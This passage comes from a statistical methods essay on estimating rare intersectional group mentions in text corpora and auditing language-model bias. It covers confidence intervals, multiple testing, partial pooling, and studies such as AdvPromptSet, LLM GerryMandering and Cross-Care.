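Multiplying two terms' document shares gives only a first estimate of how often they appear together, because words don't occur independently. Long documents are more likely to contain any given word. Suppose each of two terms appears in 1.5% of long documents and 0.5% of short ones, and half of all documents are long. Each term then has a document share of 1%, so independence predicts 100 co-mentions (documents with both terms) per million. The actual number is 125, even if the terms are otherwise unrelated. Topics can have a larger effect. A university's diversity statement may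 list transgender and Indigenous students in one sentence, while a page of football results is unlikely to contain either word.

Counts from ROBBIE, which also supplied the Common Crawl figures, show how far real text can depart from independence. Esiobu and colleagues built AdvPromptSet, a set of about 200,000 prompts, from sentences in online comments. Each prompt has labels for the groups it mentions. The "transgender" label appears on 2,657 prompts and the label for gay and lesbian people on 11,854. If the labels were independent, about 158 prompts would have both, but the published count is 299. That count leaves out prompts with a second gender or sexuality label, so the full number is probably higher.

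If the labels "asian" and "female" were independent, about 1,900 prompts would have both, but the published number is 163. Excluding prompts with a second race or gender label explains part of this shortfall. The prompts are also short and average only 1.3 labels each, so most have no room for a second group.

Co-mentions can also refer to different people, like the Black senator and the woman interviewer in the earlier example. Esiobu and colleagues acknowledge that their data has this problem, because the labels apply to the whole sentence. For example, one of their prompts mentions gay people coming to a Christian bakery, but no gay Christians.

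A tagger that marks the exact words naming each group gives more detail. In *Unveiling Social Media Comments with a Novel Named Entity Recognition System*, Carvallo, Quiroga and colleagues (2024) trained one on hostile comments and suggested it could help with intersectional analysis. The tagger found 80% of the mentions of ethnicity in their test and 73% of the mentions of gender. But it tags each mention separately, so someone still has to work out whether "Asian" and "woman" refer to the same person.

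Reading a sample of the matches is more direct. If a researcher reads 100 of the 6,500 C4 documents and finds that 30 describe an Indigenous transgender person, the true proportion is probably between 22% and 40%, or about 1,400 to 2,600 documents in the whole corpus.

### Seventeen toxic replies out of 29

Esiobu and colleagues used AdvPromptSet to test whether a model responds differently to text about different combined groups. They gave each prompt to GPT2-XL and used a classifier to judge whether the continuation was toxic. They reported benign and toxic prompts separately, since toxic prompts tend to produce toxic continuations. GPT2-XL was released in 2019 and is long out of date, but the published counts make this an unusually good case for checking how much can be learned about combined groups with few prompts.

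| Labels | Benign prompts | Toxic replies | Toxic prompts | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, female | 134 | 6.7% | 29 | 58.6% |
| Asian, male | 68 | 11.8% | 23 | 52.2% |
| Black, female | 543 | 8.1% | 145 | 44.8% |
| Black, male | 703 | 10.8% | 192 | 46.4% |
| White, female | 639 | 11.1% | 239 | 49.4% |
| White, male | 2,670 | 11.6% | 1,105 | 49.7% |

One paper reports that, among toxic prompts, GPT2-XL replies toxically most often to those labelled "asian", especially if they are also labelled "female". The rate for prompts with both labels is 58.6%, or 17 toxic replies out of 29. Two fewer toxic replies would have reduced it to 51.7%, below the rate for Asian men.

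A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 17 out of 29, p = 0.586, and the formula gives:

(0.652 ± 0.191) / 1.132 = 0.41 to 0.74

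The true rate for prompts labelled "asian" and "female" could therefore be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. For "white" and "male", the interval is only 47% to 53%. If the two true rates were equal, a gap of nine points or more would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.34). The interval for the gap runs from 9 points lower for Asian women than for white men to 25 points higher, so the results are compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

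The benign prompts add to the doubt, because on those Asian women have the lowest rate of the six groups, though the difference from white men isn't statistically significant there either (p = 0.08). Ranking the groups by the published percentages would make the model look most hostile to Asian women on one set of prompts and least hostile to them on the other.

Larger samples can reveal smaller differences. On benign prompts, GPT2-XL gave toxic replies to 12.2% of 975 prompts labelled "female" and "muslim" and to 7.5% of 1,351 labelled "female" and "christian". This gap is about half the size of the one between Asian women and white men, but chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 trials. It doesn't prove that the word "Muslim" caused the toxic replies, because the prompts are real comments, and those about Muslim women may differ in subject and tone from those about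 Christian women.

Esiobu and colleagues would have needed about 315 toxic prompts about Asian women, nearly 11 times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point gap between Asian women and white men. They also report a "significant increase" in toxicity for toxic prompts labelled both transgender and gay or lesbian, where 28 of 44 replies were toxic. Compared with the other three combinations of gender and sexuality in their table, that increase is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

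### What a minimum of 20 does

Esiobu and colleagues published results only for cells with at least 20 benign and 20 toxic prompts. This minimum prevents the worst cases, such as a rate of 100% from a single prompt, but 20 prompts is still very few. The table gives the Wilson interval when half of the replies are toxic.

| Prompts | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
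| 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many prompts.

The full table has 19 cells across four pairs of axes. Toxic-reply rates range from 38% to 64% in cells with fewer than 70 toxic prompts, but only from 49% to 57% in cells with more than 200. The smallest cells have both the highest and the lowest rates, as we would expect if much of the variation were chance.

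A minimum also excludes some groups. If all the labels were eligible, the four pairs of axes would have 84 cells, so 65 are missing. None of the published cells includes Latino people, although 3,032 prompts have that label. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that markedness explains some of the missing cells for heterosexual people. Raising the minimum to 100 prompts of each kind would narrow the intervals but remove all cells for Asian and Jewish people.

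A fixed minimum also doesn't account for how common the outcome is. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how small a group can be before a test for discrimination in a system's decisions becomes useless. If half of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of 10 people needs at least nine unfavourable decisions before the difference is statistically significant. If 30% are unfavourable, six are enough. If 90% are unfavourable, the test can't detect discrimination in any group of fewer than 35 people, even if every decision goes against them, because 35 unfavourable decisions in a row would happen by chance 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). A minimum of 20 would be too low in that case, but possibly higher than necessary in others.

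*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this work with a score called significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain. If the confidence interval for the gap includes zero, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. In the comparisons above, the 8.9-point gap between Asian women and white men scores zero, while the 4.7-point gap between Muslim and Christian women scores about 2.2. The score discourages developers from retraining a model to fix a difference that may not exist. But a small group will nearly always score zero, even if the model treats it badly, so a zero should be taken to mean that a gap hasn't been established, not that the model is fair.

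### Zero matches and many tests

Some cells contain no matches at all. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate in such cases: if an event never happens in n trials, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n. The rule comes from finding the rate p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 100,000 sampled documents mentions both "transgender" and "indigenous", the true rate could still be 30 per million, or about 11,000 documents in C4. That is more than the 6,500 expected if the two terms occurred independently, so the sample would not show that the combination is unusually rare. Similarly, if a model gave no toxic replies to 20 prompts, its true rate of toxic replies could still be about 15%.

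Searching through many cells creates the opposite risk, of finding differences that aren't real. The 19 published cells have two rates each, for a total of 38. If a researcher compared each rate with a benchmark at the usual 5% level and no real differences existed, about two would appear significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 86%.

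The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.13% here. This stricter threshold makes small cells even less informative. With 29 prompts about Asian women, the gap from white men would have to reach about 18 points to be significant if it were the only comparison tested, and about 30 points after the correction.

The number of tests to correct for is partly a matter of judgement. The difference between Muslim and Christian women easily passes the threshold for 38 tests. But a researcher who noticed it while browsing the table could have compared any two of the 19 cells, which gives 342 possible comparisons across both kinds of prompt. The difference narrowly misses the threshold for 342 tests. Choosing a few comparisons before looking at the results avoids most of this problem.

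### Searching for the gaps

A researcher may want to find out which combinations are too rare before testing anything. Listing every rare combination is repetitive, because a dataset with hardly any mentions of older Muslims must also have hardly any of older Muslim women, men or widows. Asudeh and colleagues' method lists only the most general gaps, so it would leave out these narrower groups.

A pattern describes a combination of groups by giving a value for some axes and leaving the others open. For example, "older Muslims" leaves gender open. A pattern is uncovered if it has fewer matches than a threshold set by the user. An uncovered pattern is maximal if leaving any one of its values open would bring the number of matches to the threshold or above.

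Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 descriptions of people whose gender, age and religion are all known, and the threshold is 30.

| | Younger women | Younger men | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 300 | 400 | 80 | 100 |
| Muslim | 25 | 74 | 9 | 12 |

The search starts with single values, and all six pass, since even the rarest, "Muslim", has 120 descriptions. Among the pairs, only "older Muslims" fails, with 9 + 12 = 21. The search can then skip older Muslim women and older Muslim men, because they belong to a group already below the threshold. Among the remaining cells, only younger Muslim women fails, with 25. This gap is also maximal, because younger Muslims (99), Muslim women (34) and younger women (325) all pass. The method therefore reports two gaps instead of four.

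It also helps decide what to collect. Raising every pair to the threshold would take nine more descriptions of older Muslims, while raising every cell to it would take 44 more descriptions.

With a threshold of only 10, Asudeh and colleagues found 65 maximal gaps in the COMPAS data, even though every individual value met the threshold. Nineteen of these gaps, including the one for widowed Hispanic people, involved just two axes. The list can become unmanageable as axes are added. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal gaps at a threshold of 50. Asudeh and colleagues prove that the number of gaps grows exponentially in the worst case, so no algorithm can always list them quickly.

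They leave it to a human expert to decide which gaps matter and to rule out impossible combinations. One of their examples is a pregnant man. Some transgender men become pregnant, so a rule like this could remove a real group from the analysis because it is small.

The method also assumes that every record has a value on every axis, but a text may mention "a Muslim woman" without giving her age. Leaving her age unspecified would count her among Muslim women but in neither age group, so the counts for groups that combine all three axes would be too low. A researcher applying the method to a corpus would need to report how often each axis is unstated.

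### Every region, but not every place

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, ran a similar check on a far larger scale, but for regions and cultural topics instead of groups of people. They used web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of the 30.9 billion web documents in their starting set, which came from the FineWeb and FineWeb-2 collections. They crossed 19 world regions with 14 cultural topics, such as values, dialects and social relationships. All 266 combinations had at least 50 documents, but the amount of text varied between regions by a factor of more than a hundred.

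An earlier version of the analysis found no adequate evidence for any topic in the Caribbean because it used only about one-fiftieth of the English text. When all of that text was included, the number of English documents from the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million and the gap disappeared. The region's other main languages still supply only about 5% of its text.

Gaps reappeared when Al Ghussin and colleagues divided the regions into locales, each a pairing of a language and a country or territory, such as Arabic in Egypt. About 9.6% of the combinations of locale and topic had fewer than 50 documents. Chichewa in Malawi had fewer than 50 on all 14 topics. It had only 546 documents in total, an average of 39 per topic.

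The 9.6% figure depends heavily on how the researchers assigned topics. They split each cluster of documents among all 14 topics in proportion to how well it matched each one. Most clusters matched many topics almost equally, so nearly every cell received something. When they assigned each cluster to a single topic instead, the share of cells below 50 rose to about 51%. The topic labels are also unreliable, since they agreed with two human annotators' joint decisions only 22% of the time.

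Al Ghussin and colleagues randomly changed most of the labels and found that all 266 regional cells still passed. Random changes spread documents across topics, though, so the cells were very unlikely to fail. The results are convincing evidence that the collection has plenty of text from every region, but much weaker evidence that it has enough on every topic.

Documents from the same website also tend to resemble each other, so 50 of them may contain much less information than 50 from different sites. In 34% of locales, more than half of the documents came from a single web domain. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

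effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of documents per site and ρ measures how similar documents on the same site are, from 0 (no more similar than documents from different sites) to 1 (identical). If 50 documents come from five sites with 10 each and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 50 / 5.5, or nine, independent documents. The same reduction applies to a combined group whose mentions come mainly from one charity's website or one widely reprinted news story.

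### Enough to measure and enough to learn from

A search of an entire corpus has no sampling error. If 6,500 documents in C4 contain both "transgender" and "indigenous", that count is exact, even if some of the documents don't refer to people who are both. Sampling error arises when a researcher searches only part of the corpus, or reads only some of the matches to see what they describe. Estimating a term's frequency from a sample to within about 10% takes roughly 400 independent matches, whatever the size of the corpus. Comparing how writers portray the group in news, fiction and medical text takes roughly 400 in each.

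A count of mentions doesn't measure how much a model can learn about a group. A thousand copies of one press release about Indigenous transgender people would make the group easy to count but teach a model little beyond the release's contents. A model can also learn from text that a search for the combined group would miss, including passages about transgender people or Indigenous people separately.

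Asudeh and colleagues tested learning directly, though with a simple decision tree instead of a language model. They trained the tree on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, and varied how many of the 100 Hispanic women in the data it could learn from. With none, it was right less than half the time for Hispanic women. Accuracy for this group rose as they added more, and the improvement slowed after about 40, which they note is close to the common rule of thumb of 30 cases per group. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so checking only that figure would not have revealed the problem.

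The figure of 40 is very approximate, because the researchers tested each version on the same 20 women, so changing one prediction changes the accuracy by five percentage points. It also comes from a model that had only four pieces of information about each person. A language model has to learn far more than one yes-or-no prediction, so neither 30 nor 40 is a sensible target for a training corpus.

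Another result from Asudeh and colleagues suggests that no single number would suit every group. When they removed all women whose race was recorded as "other" from the training data, the decision tree was right for 39% of those women. When they removed the men in that racial category, it was right for 59% of the men. They attribute the difference to the men being more similar to the people who remained in the data.

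## Estimating rare combinations from their parts

A corpus sample with only 40 passages about older gay men may have thousands about older people and thousands about gay men. If writers portray older gay men roughly as their portrayals of the two larger groups would suggest, a researcher can use the passages about those groups to improve an estimate that would be unreliable from 40 passages alone.

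### Additive predictions and interactions

An additive prediction starts from the average for everyone and adds a separate effect for each identity:

additive prediction = overall average + effect of A + effect of B

The effect of an identity is the difference between its average and the overall average. An interaction is whatever the prediction leaves over:

interaction = observed average − additive prediction

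Suppose 12% of all passages about people mention illness, compared with 22% of those about older people and 15% of those about gay men. The two groups' shares are 10 and 3 percentage points above the overall share, so adding both effects gives a prediction of 12 + 10 + 3 = 25% for older gay men. If 14 of the 40 passages about older gay men mention illness, the observed share is 35%, and the interaction is the 10-point difference from the prediction. But the 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from 22% to 50%, so the true share could still be 25%.

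The size of an interaction depends on the scale, meaning whether the parts are combined by adding or multiplying. The shares for older people and gay men are 1.83 and 1.25 times the overall share. Multiplying the overall share by both ratios predicts 27.5%, which reduces the interaction to 7.5 points from what adding gives. Multiplying is the usual choice for the frequency of mentions, as in the earlier calculation for "transgender" and "indigenous". Researchers should choose the scale before looking at the results.

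### A screen for interactions

Many audits of language models report intersectional bias when a model treats a combination of identities worse than either identity alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule misleads. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. On a graph with one axis for each trait, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from a Hindu man, which is farther than the 3 or 4 points that either difference produces alone. The rule counts this as intersectional bias, even though the two effects have only added up. It can also miss a real interaction when two identities shift the ratings in opposite directions and their effects nearly cancel.

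Their November 2026 study audits the responses of models rather than training text. The researchers generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion, and caste or community. Each persona appears in a short everyday scene, such as people waiting for a ferry. Thirteen open models with up to 24 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items about traits such as extraversion, empathy and anxiety.

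The screen has four steps:

1. Fit a regression that gives every identity its own effect and includes no combinations.
2. For each pair of identities, average the differences between the actual ratings and the predicted ones. The length of this average difference, across all traits together, measures the interaction.
3. Create 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping each persona's predicted ratings and randomly flipping the sign of its leftover difference. This preserves the separate effects and cancels any interaction.
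4. Flag a pair only if its score, adjusted for the number of personas, is higher than the top score in 95% of the artificial datasets.

The six attributes produce 971 pairs. Rahul and colleagues skipped the 186 pairs of caste and religion, because they had let caste restrict which religions a persona could have. They also skipped 47 pairs of caste and class with fewer than 50 personas each, which left 738.

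The researchers checked the screen on 150 datasets built to contain no interactions. The usual rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the screen. When they planted interactions, the screen found 84% of them, while the usual rule found 32% even with the same significance test.

Rounding ratings to whole numbers can make two identities appear to interact when their effects on the underlying score simply add. Suppose a model's underlying score for a persona is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. In artificial datasets with rounded answers, the screen raised a false alarm in 20% of cases, or 40% if flags explained by rounding also count as false. A corpus study that sorts passages into negative, neutral and positive would have the same problem.

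### Few interactions, and one hidden by sparse data

Averaged over the 13 open models, the screen flagged 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) when Rahul and colleagues combined the items into nine trait scores, and 55 (7.5%) when they kept the items separate. The usual rule flagged 52 pairs on the trait scores, but the screen flagged only about nine of those.

The strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. In all 13 models, ratings of transgender personas described as queer, and of those described as heterosexual, differed from the sum of the two labels' separate effects. The differences were small, with a typical model giving queer transgender personas anxiety scores 0.28 points lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 21. That reduction weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts, and only about half of all flagged pairs were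 significant again in a new sample of personas. The evidence that these two attributes interact is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the direction of the effect.

Caste was harder to study. Crossing 31 caste and community labels with six classes gives 186 pairs, with an average of only 54 personas each. The screen found no caste pair that interacted in more than four of the 13 models. Rahul and colleagues then tested one combination directly with counterfactuals, which are copies of a persona with only chosen labels changed. They compared four versions of each persona: a rich Brahmin, a rich Dalit, a poor working-class Brahmin and a poor working-class Dalit. The interaction is:

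both labels changed − only caste changed − only class changed + neither changed

Everything else about the persona stays the same, so differences in age, religion or scene cancel out. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction was larger than in a control test that made small changes to age and class. The models rated poor Dalit personas as more conscientious and less extraverted than expected from the two labels separately. The screen had too little data to detect this.

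A researcher studying a corpus can use the additive prediction and the sign-flipping test, but not the experimental design, because writers don't assign identities at random. If passages about older gay men are also more often about poor men, the researcher has to include each person's class in the regression, and most passages never state it. Counterfactuals don't work either, because replacing "rich Brahmin" with "poor Dalit" in a newspaper article can show how a model responds to the altered article, but not how journalists write about poor Dalits.

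The screen is also weakest on narrow stereotypes. A stereotype that writers attach only to Asian women, for example, might involve just one or two words. When the planted interaction affected a single questionnaire item, the screen detected 53% of cases. Testing each item separately detected 97%, but nearly half of its flags were false positives.

### Real and simulated survey respondents

Additive predictions are useful only if they roughly match real combined groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this in August 2026, in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, with 15 surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. They defined groups by up to three of seven characteristics, such as race, religion and party, and calculated the answers of every group with at least 20 respondents. They also asked eight language models to predict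 how 1,000 members of each group would answer, which produced 21 million simulated sets of answers.

For real pairs of identities with at least 100 respondents, the estimated weights that best reproduced the pair's difference from the general population had medians of 0.95 and 0.95. Weights of 1 and 1 would mean that the pair's difference is exactly the sum of the two identities' differences, and weights of 1 and 0 would mean that only one identity matters. Additive groups can still be distinctive, since the squared distance between a group's answers and the population's was 2.5 times as large for groups defined by three characteristics as for those defined by one.

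The simulated respondents, by contrast, usually seemed to reflect only one of their two identities. If a model used both, its error for a pair should be close to the sum of its errors for each identity alone. In 75–82% of cases, depending on the model, the error for a single identity explained the pair's error better than the sum did. Because of random noise, this figure would be about 40% for a perfectly additive model and about 84% for a model that always used one identity. The models dropped race and religion most often relative to how much these characteristics affect real opinions.

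Adding up real answers also worked much better than simulation. The additive estimate would match a pair's actual answers if 6.2% of its respondents changed theirs, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o-mini's simulation. The additive figure understates the error because members of the pair also belong to both larger groups. When the researchers used one half of the sample for the larger groups and the other half for the pair, the figure rose to 10.6%.

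This is good evidence that additive predictions work for survey opinions, but it is weaker for the rarest groups. A single survey includes only about 30 Black Republicans, well below the 100 respondents needed for the weights. The accuracy check included groups with as few as 20 respondents, but samples that small can reveal only large interactions. Writers' portrayals of a group may also be less additive than its members' opinions. In Heiserman's experiment, for example, separate effects predicted groups' perceived warmth much less well than their perceived competence.

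A group's size is hard to predict from its parts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that combinations such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists can be only 0.14 times as common as expected if the two characteristics were independent. A researcher who assumes independence could therefore overestimate such a group's size about sevenfold, even if the parts predict its opinions fairly well.

The two studies seem to disagree about models, since Rahul and colleagues found that few pairs depart from the sum of their separate effects. This could be because the studies measured those effects differently. Suppose religion doesn't affect a model's output whenever a description also gives an age. Every persona in the Indian study has an age, so religion would have no average effect there, and the additive prediction would fit. Rennard and Xypolopoulos first measured the effect of religion alone,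 so they would see it disappear when they added an age.

### Partial pooling

A researcher with an observed share of 35% and an additive prediction of 25% can combine them. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = R × observed + (1 − R) × additive prediction

R = V / (V + W/n)

Here n is the number of passages about the group, W is the variance between passages within a group, and V is the variance of the interactions across the combined groups. R approaches 1 as n grows, so the data gradually outweigh the prediction. The table continues the example of older gay men, with the observed share held at 35%. The middle column assumes that a typical interaction is about 5 percentage points (the square root of V), and the last column assumes 2 points.

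| Passages | Estimate if interactions are typically 5 points | Estimate if interactions are typically 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| 40 | 28.5% | 25.8% |
| 400 | 33.4% | 29.6% |
| 4,000 | 34.8% | 34.0% |

The researcher usually estimates V from the data. If most combined groups are close to the sum of their parts, V is small and the method moves every group's estimate closer to its prediction.

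Pooling makes sense only when the passages are a sample of something larger. If the corpus contains exactly 40 passages about older gay men and the goal is to describe that corpus, the observed 35% needs no adjustment.

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses partial pooling to measure whether a system's decisions differ between groups. In its US census data, the smallest gender group had 9,216 people, but the smallest combination of gender, nationality and race had only 5. The paper's hierarchical model makes an additive prediction for each group, "allowing deviations justified by sufficient data". It adds effects on the log-odds scale, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%.

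The test measured how closely each method, using only 1% of a dataset, could match the results from the full dataset. The table gives the average error in the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates, so lower is better.

| Method | Census income data | COMPAS data on defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Additive model without interactions | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |

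Both models beat the raw rates. Allowing for interactions improved the estimates on the census data but worsened them on COMPAS, so most of the benefit came from sharing information across groups. Foulds and colleagues recommend the hierarchical model because its estimates stayed stable even when data were very sparse. In a separate test of predictions on new data, the hierarchical model was the only method that beat both the raw rates and a smoothed version of them on every dataset, though it was not the best method on any of them.

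Social epidemiologists use a similar method called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on a simulated health survey of 33,000 people. Five characteristics divide them into 384 groups, 37 of which have fewer than 10 members. MAIHDA treats each group's interaction as a random departure from its additive prediction, so it needs 13 coefficients for the prediction and an estimate of V, whereas a regression with every combination would need 384 coefficients.

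Leckie et al. (2025), in *The statistical advantages of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, found that how much MAIHDA improves on simple group averages depends on the pattern of inequality and the size of the groups. It is most useful when inequalities are subtle or data on marginalized groups are sparse.

Some researchers also hoped that pooling would remove interactions that arise by chance. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using shrinkage in multilevel models to understand intersectionality*, warn that this depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold in real data. The benchmark in *LLM GerryMandering* supports their warning, as MAIHDA falsely reported at least one interaction in 96.7% of the 30 datasets with rounded answers and no planted interactions. Pooling can therefore improve estimates across many groups without reliably identifying which groups interact.

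### When pooling erases an interaction

Partial pooling treats a small group as the sum of its parts unless there is enough data to support a different estimate. Many people who study intersectionality dispute that assumption. Crenshaw argued that Black women sometimes face discrimination that is more than racism and sexism added together. When there is little text about Black women, partial pooling falls back on adding the separate effects of race and gender, which leaves out the combined effect she described. The less text there is about a group, the larger its difference from the sum must be to change the estimate, and the text may be scarce because of the neglect that the researcher wants to measure.

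The estimates for the parts can be misleading too. If most passages about women describe white women, the estimated effect of being a woman mainly reflects how writers portray white women, and the prediction for Black women relies on that estimate. Evans and colleagues also point out that if the smallest groups all belong to one minority, the method pulls that minority's estimates towards the prediction more than anyone else's.

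Defenders of pooling can reply that it shifts estimates less when there is more data. With 4,000 passages, the estimate in the example is within one point of the observed share under either assumption about V. Raw figures can also mislead, because small groups often look distinctive by chance.

The reply works when more data are available, but for rare groups they often aren't. If the true interaction is 10 points and the researcher can find only 40 passages, the estimate will be just 0.8 to 3.5 points above the prediction, even if the sample reflects the interaction perfectly. With no passages, the estimate equals the prediction and contains no evidence about the group.

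The reply is also weaker when one group is an exception and hundreds of other combinations are nearly additive. V will then be small, and even 400 passages may recover less than half of a real interaction. More passages do not help if the matches are wrong, for instance because "gay" and "older" describe different people in a passage.

V itself is hard to estimate from small groups. *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age*, a Dutch study, divided participants into 53 groups of between 1 and 66 people. Differences between groups accounted for 5.0% of the variation in mental health, but only 0.1% after the researchers included the additive effects. Additive effects may explain nearly all the differences between these groups, but with so few people in each, the study could easily have missed moderate interactions. Evans and colleagues stress that failing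 to find a significant interaction neither proves nor disproves that a group has distinct experiences.

Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the observed share, the number of passages and the additive prediction next to the pooled estimate. Readers can then see how much of the estimate comes from text about the group.

### Alternatives to pooling

Merging small categories is the simplest alternative, but it makes a stronger assumption than pooling because it treats the groups as identical, while an additive prediction allows them to differ. Foulds and colleagues combined Native Americans with "other" in the census data because both categories were small, so their results include no estimate for Native American women. *The Unheeded Layers of Health Inequity* gives the example of health research that uses "Asian" as a single category, concealing marked differences between Chinese,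 Filipino and South Asian people. Merging is reasonable when the researcher has evidence that the groups are alike on the outcome in question, but a small count is not evidence of that.

When possible, the best option is to collect more data about the group. Survey researchers oversample small groups, which means they deliberately recruit extra members. Researchers studying a corpus can do the equivalent by searching all of it for text about the group instead of relying on a random sample. They can also look for new sources, such as oral histories or community newspapers. Text from outside the corpus can show how other writers portray the group, and developers can train on it, but it isn't evidence of how the original corpus portrays the group. The picture also depends on the source, since a charity's website and a court archive would portray older gay men very differently.

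The Pew study is a strong reason not to use synthetic text as evidence about a rare group, even though generating it is cheaper and would quickly raise the number of mentions. The models tended to keep one identity and drop the other, and they disproportionately dropped minority identities. GPT-4o-mini retained Black, Hispanic, Asian and Jewish identities about 19 to 23 percentage points less often than real opinions warranted, and white identity 16 points more often. Telling the model to consider both identities made almost no difference. The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had the same problem, though the researchers tested them on only two surveys and both companies have since released stronger models.

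These results concern survey answers, so synthetic stories or articles might do better. But a researcher would need real text about the group to check them, and synthetic text is generated because real text is scarce. For small groups in surveys, Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend multilevel regression and post-stratification, which combines partial pooling with weights that match the population.

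When a group has only 40 passages, a researcher can also read them all. The researcher can then check whether the 14 passages that mention illness describe 14 men or repeat one news story, and whether the writers are discussing HIV, dementia or a cold. Reading may also reveal themes that nobody thought to count, such as a partner's exclusion from a funeral. *A quantitative approach to the intersectional study of mental health inequalities* similarly recommends adding qualitative work to MAIHDA, because a group can have distinct experiences even where MAIHDA detects no interaction. Forty passages can show that such themes exist and what form they take, but are too few to estimate how common the themes are in other text.

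## Whether corpus counts predict model behaviour

Even an exact count can be a poor guide to what a model will do. Meta's researchers suggested that Llama 2 might write "he" more often than "she" because "he" is more common in its corpus, but they did not test this. Other researchers have compared counts with model behaviour, and their results depend heavily on what they counted and how they queried the model.

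### Mentions, co-mentions and outputs

Corpus counts can measure how often a group appears overall or how often it appears alongside a particular topic, such as nursing, but neither count measures what a model writes.

A corpus might contain 100 sentences about women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are engineers, and 300 about men, of whom 60 are nurses and 240 are engineers. A model that reproduced these proportions would complete "The woman works as a" with "nurse" 80% of the time. Tripling the number of sentences about women, with the same proportion of nurses, would not change that figure. But if the model were asked for the gender of an engineer, the tripling would raise the share of answers that were women from 8% (20 in 260) to 20% (60 in 300). A group's overall frequency should therefore matter more when the prompt gives a topic and the model supplies the group than when the prompt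 gives the group.

### Diseases in The Pile

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often terms for 89 diseases appear near terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They searched The Pile, an 825 GB English corpus, and adapted their group terms from HolisticBias. They tried windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens and found the same top group with each. They reported results for 250 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph.

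They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile. They wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease by the average score the model gave them. For 15 of the diseases, they also had official US figures on prevalence. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

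A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Corpus and model: top racial group | Generally poor agreement; white was top in the corpus for 87 of 89 diseases |
| Corpus and model: second-lowest racial group | Indigenous in the corpus for 86 diseases, Hispanic in the models for almost all |
| Corpus and model: lowest racial group | Pacific Islander in both |
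| Model and real prevalence | τ near zero for both race and gender |
| Corpus and real prevalence | White usually first in the corpus, Indigenous often first in reality |

The models usually followed the corpus counts more closely than real prevalence, especially for gender. Agreement was no better for diseases that The Pile mentions often. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in medical facts.

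That conclusion may be right, but prevalence is not a fair benchmark for either the corpus or the models. The official figures are rates within each group, while the corpus counts also depend on the group's size. If 10% of white Americans and 15% of Indigenous Americans had a disease, there would still be more than 50 white patients for every Indigenous one. A corpus that mentioned every patient once would mention white patients most often, and anyone completing the sentence about who the patients "usually" are would name white people too.

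The model rankings also seem to reflect the group names more than the diseases. In Llama 2 70B, Black people ranked first for 70 of the 89 diseases in English and for all 89 in Spanish, while white people ranked first for all 89 in Chinese and French. The model may assign one group's name a higher probability in that sentence, whatever the disease. Subtracting the score for the same sentence without a disease would have helped separate the effect of the name from that of the disease. The corpus counts have a similar weakness, because Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to run a program that distinguishes "white" people from "white blood cells" on the whole corpus.

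The gender comparison is also coarse. It has only two groups, so the model's ranking for each disease is either right or wrong, and the published scores for Llama 2 are all multiples of 1/15. A score of −0.07 means that the model ranked men and women correctly for 7 of 15 diseases. Chen and colleagues left combined groups to future work.

### Disease mentions and GPT-4

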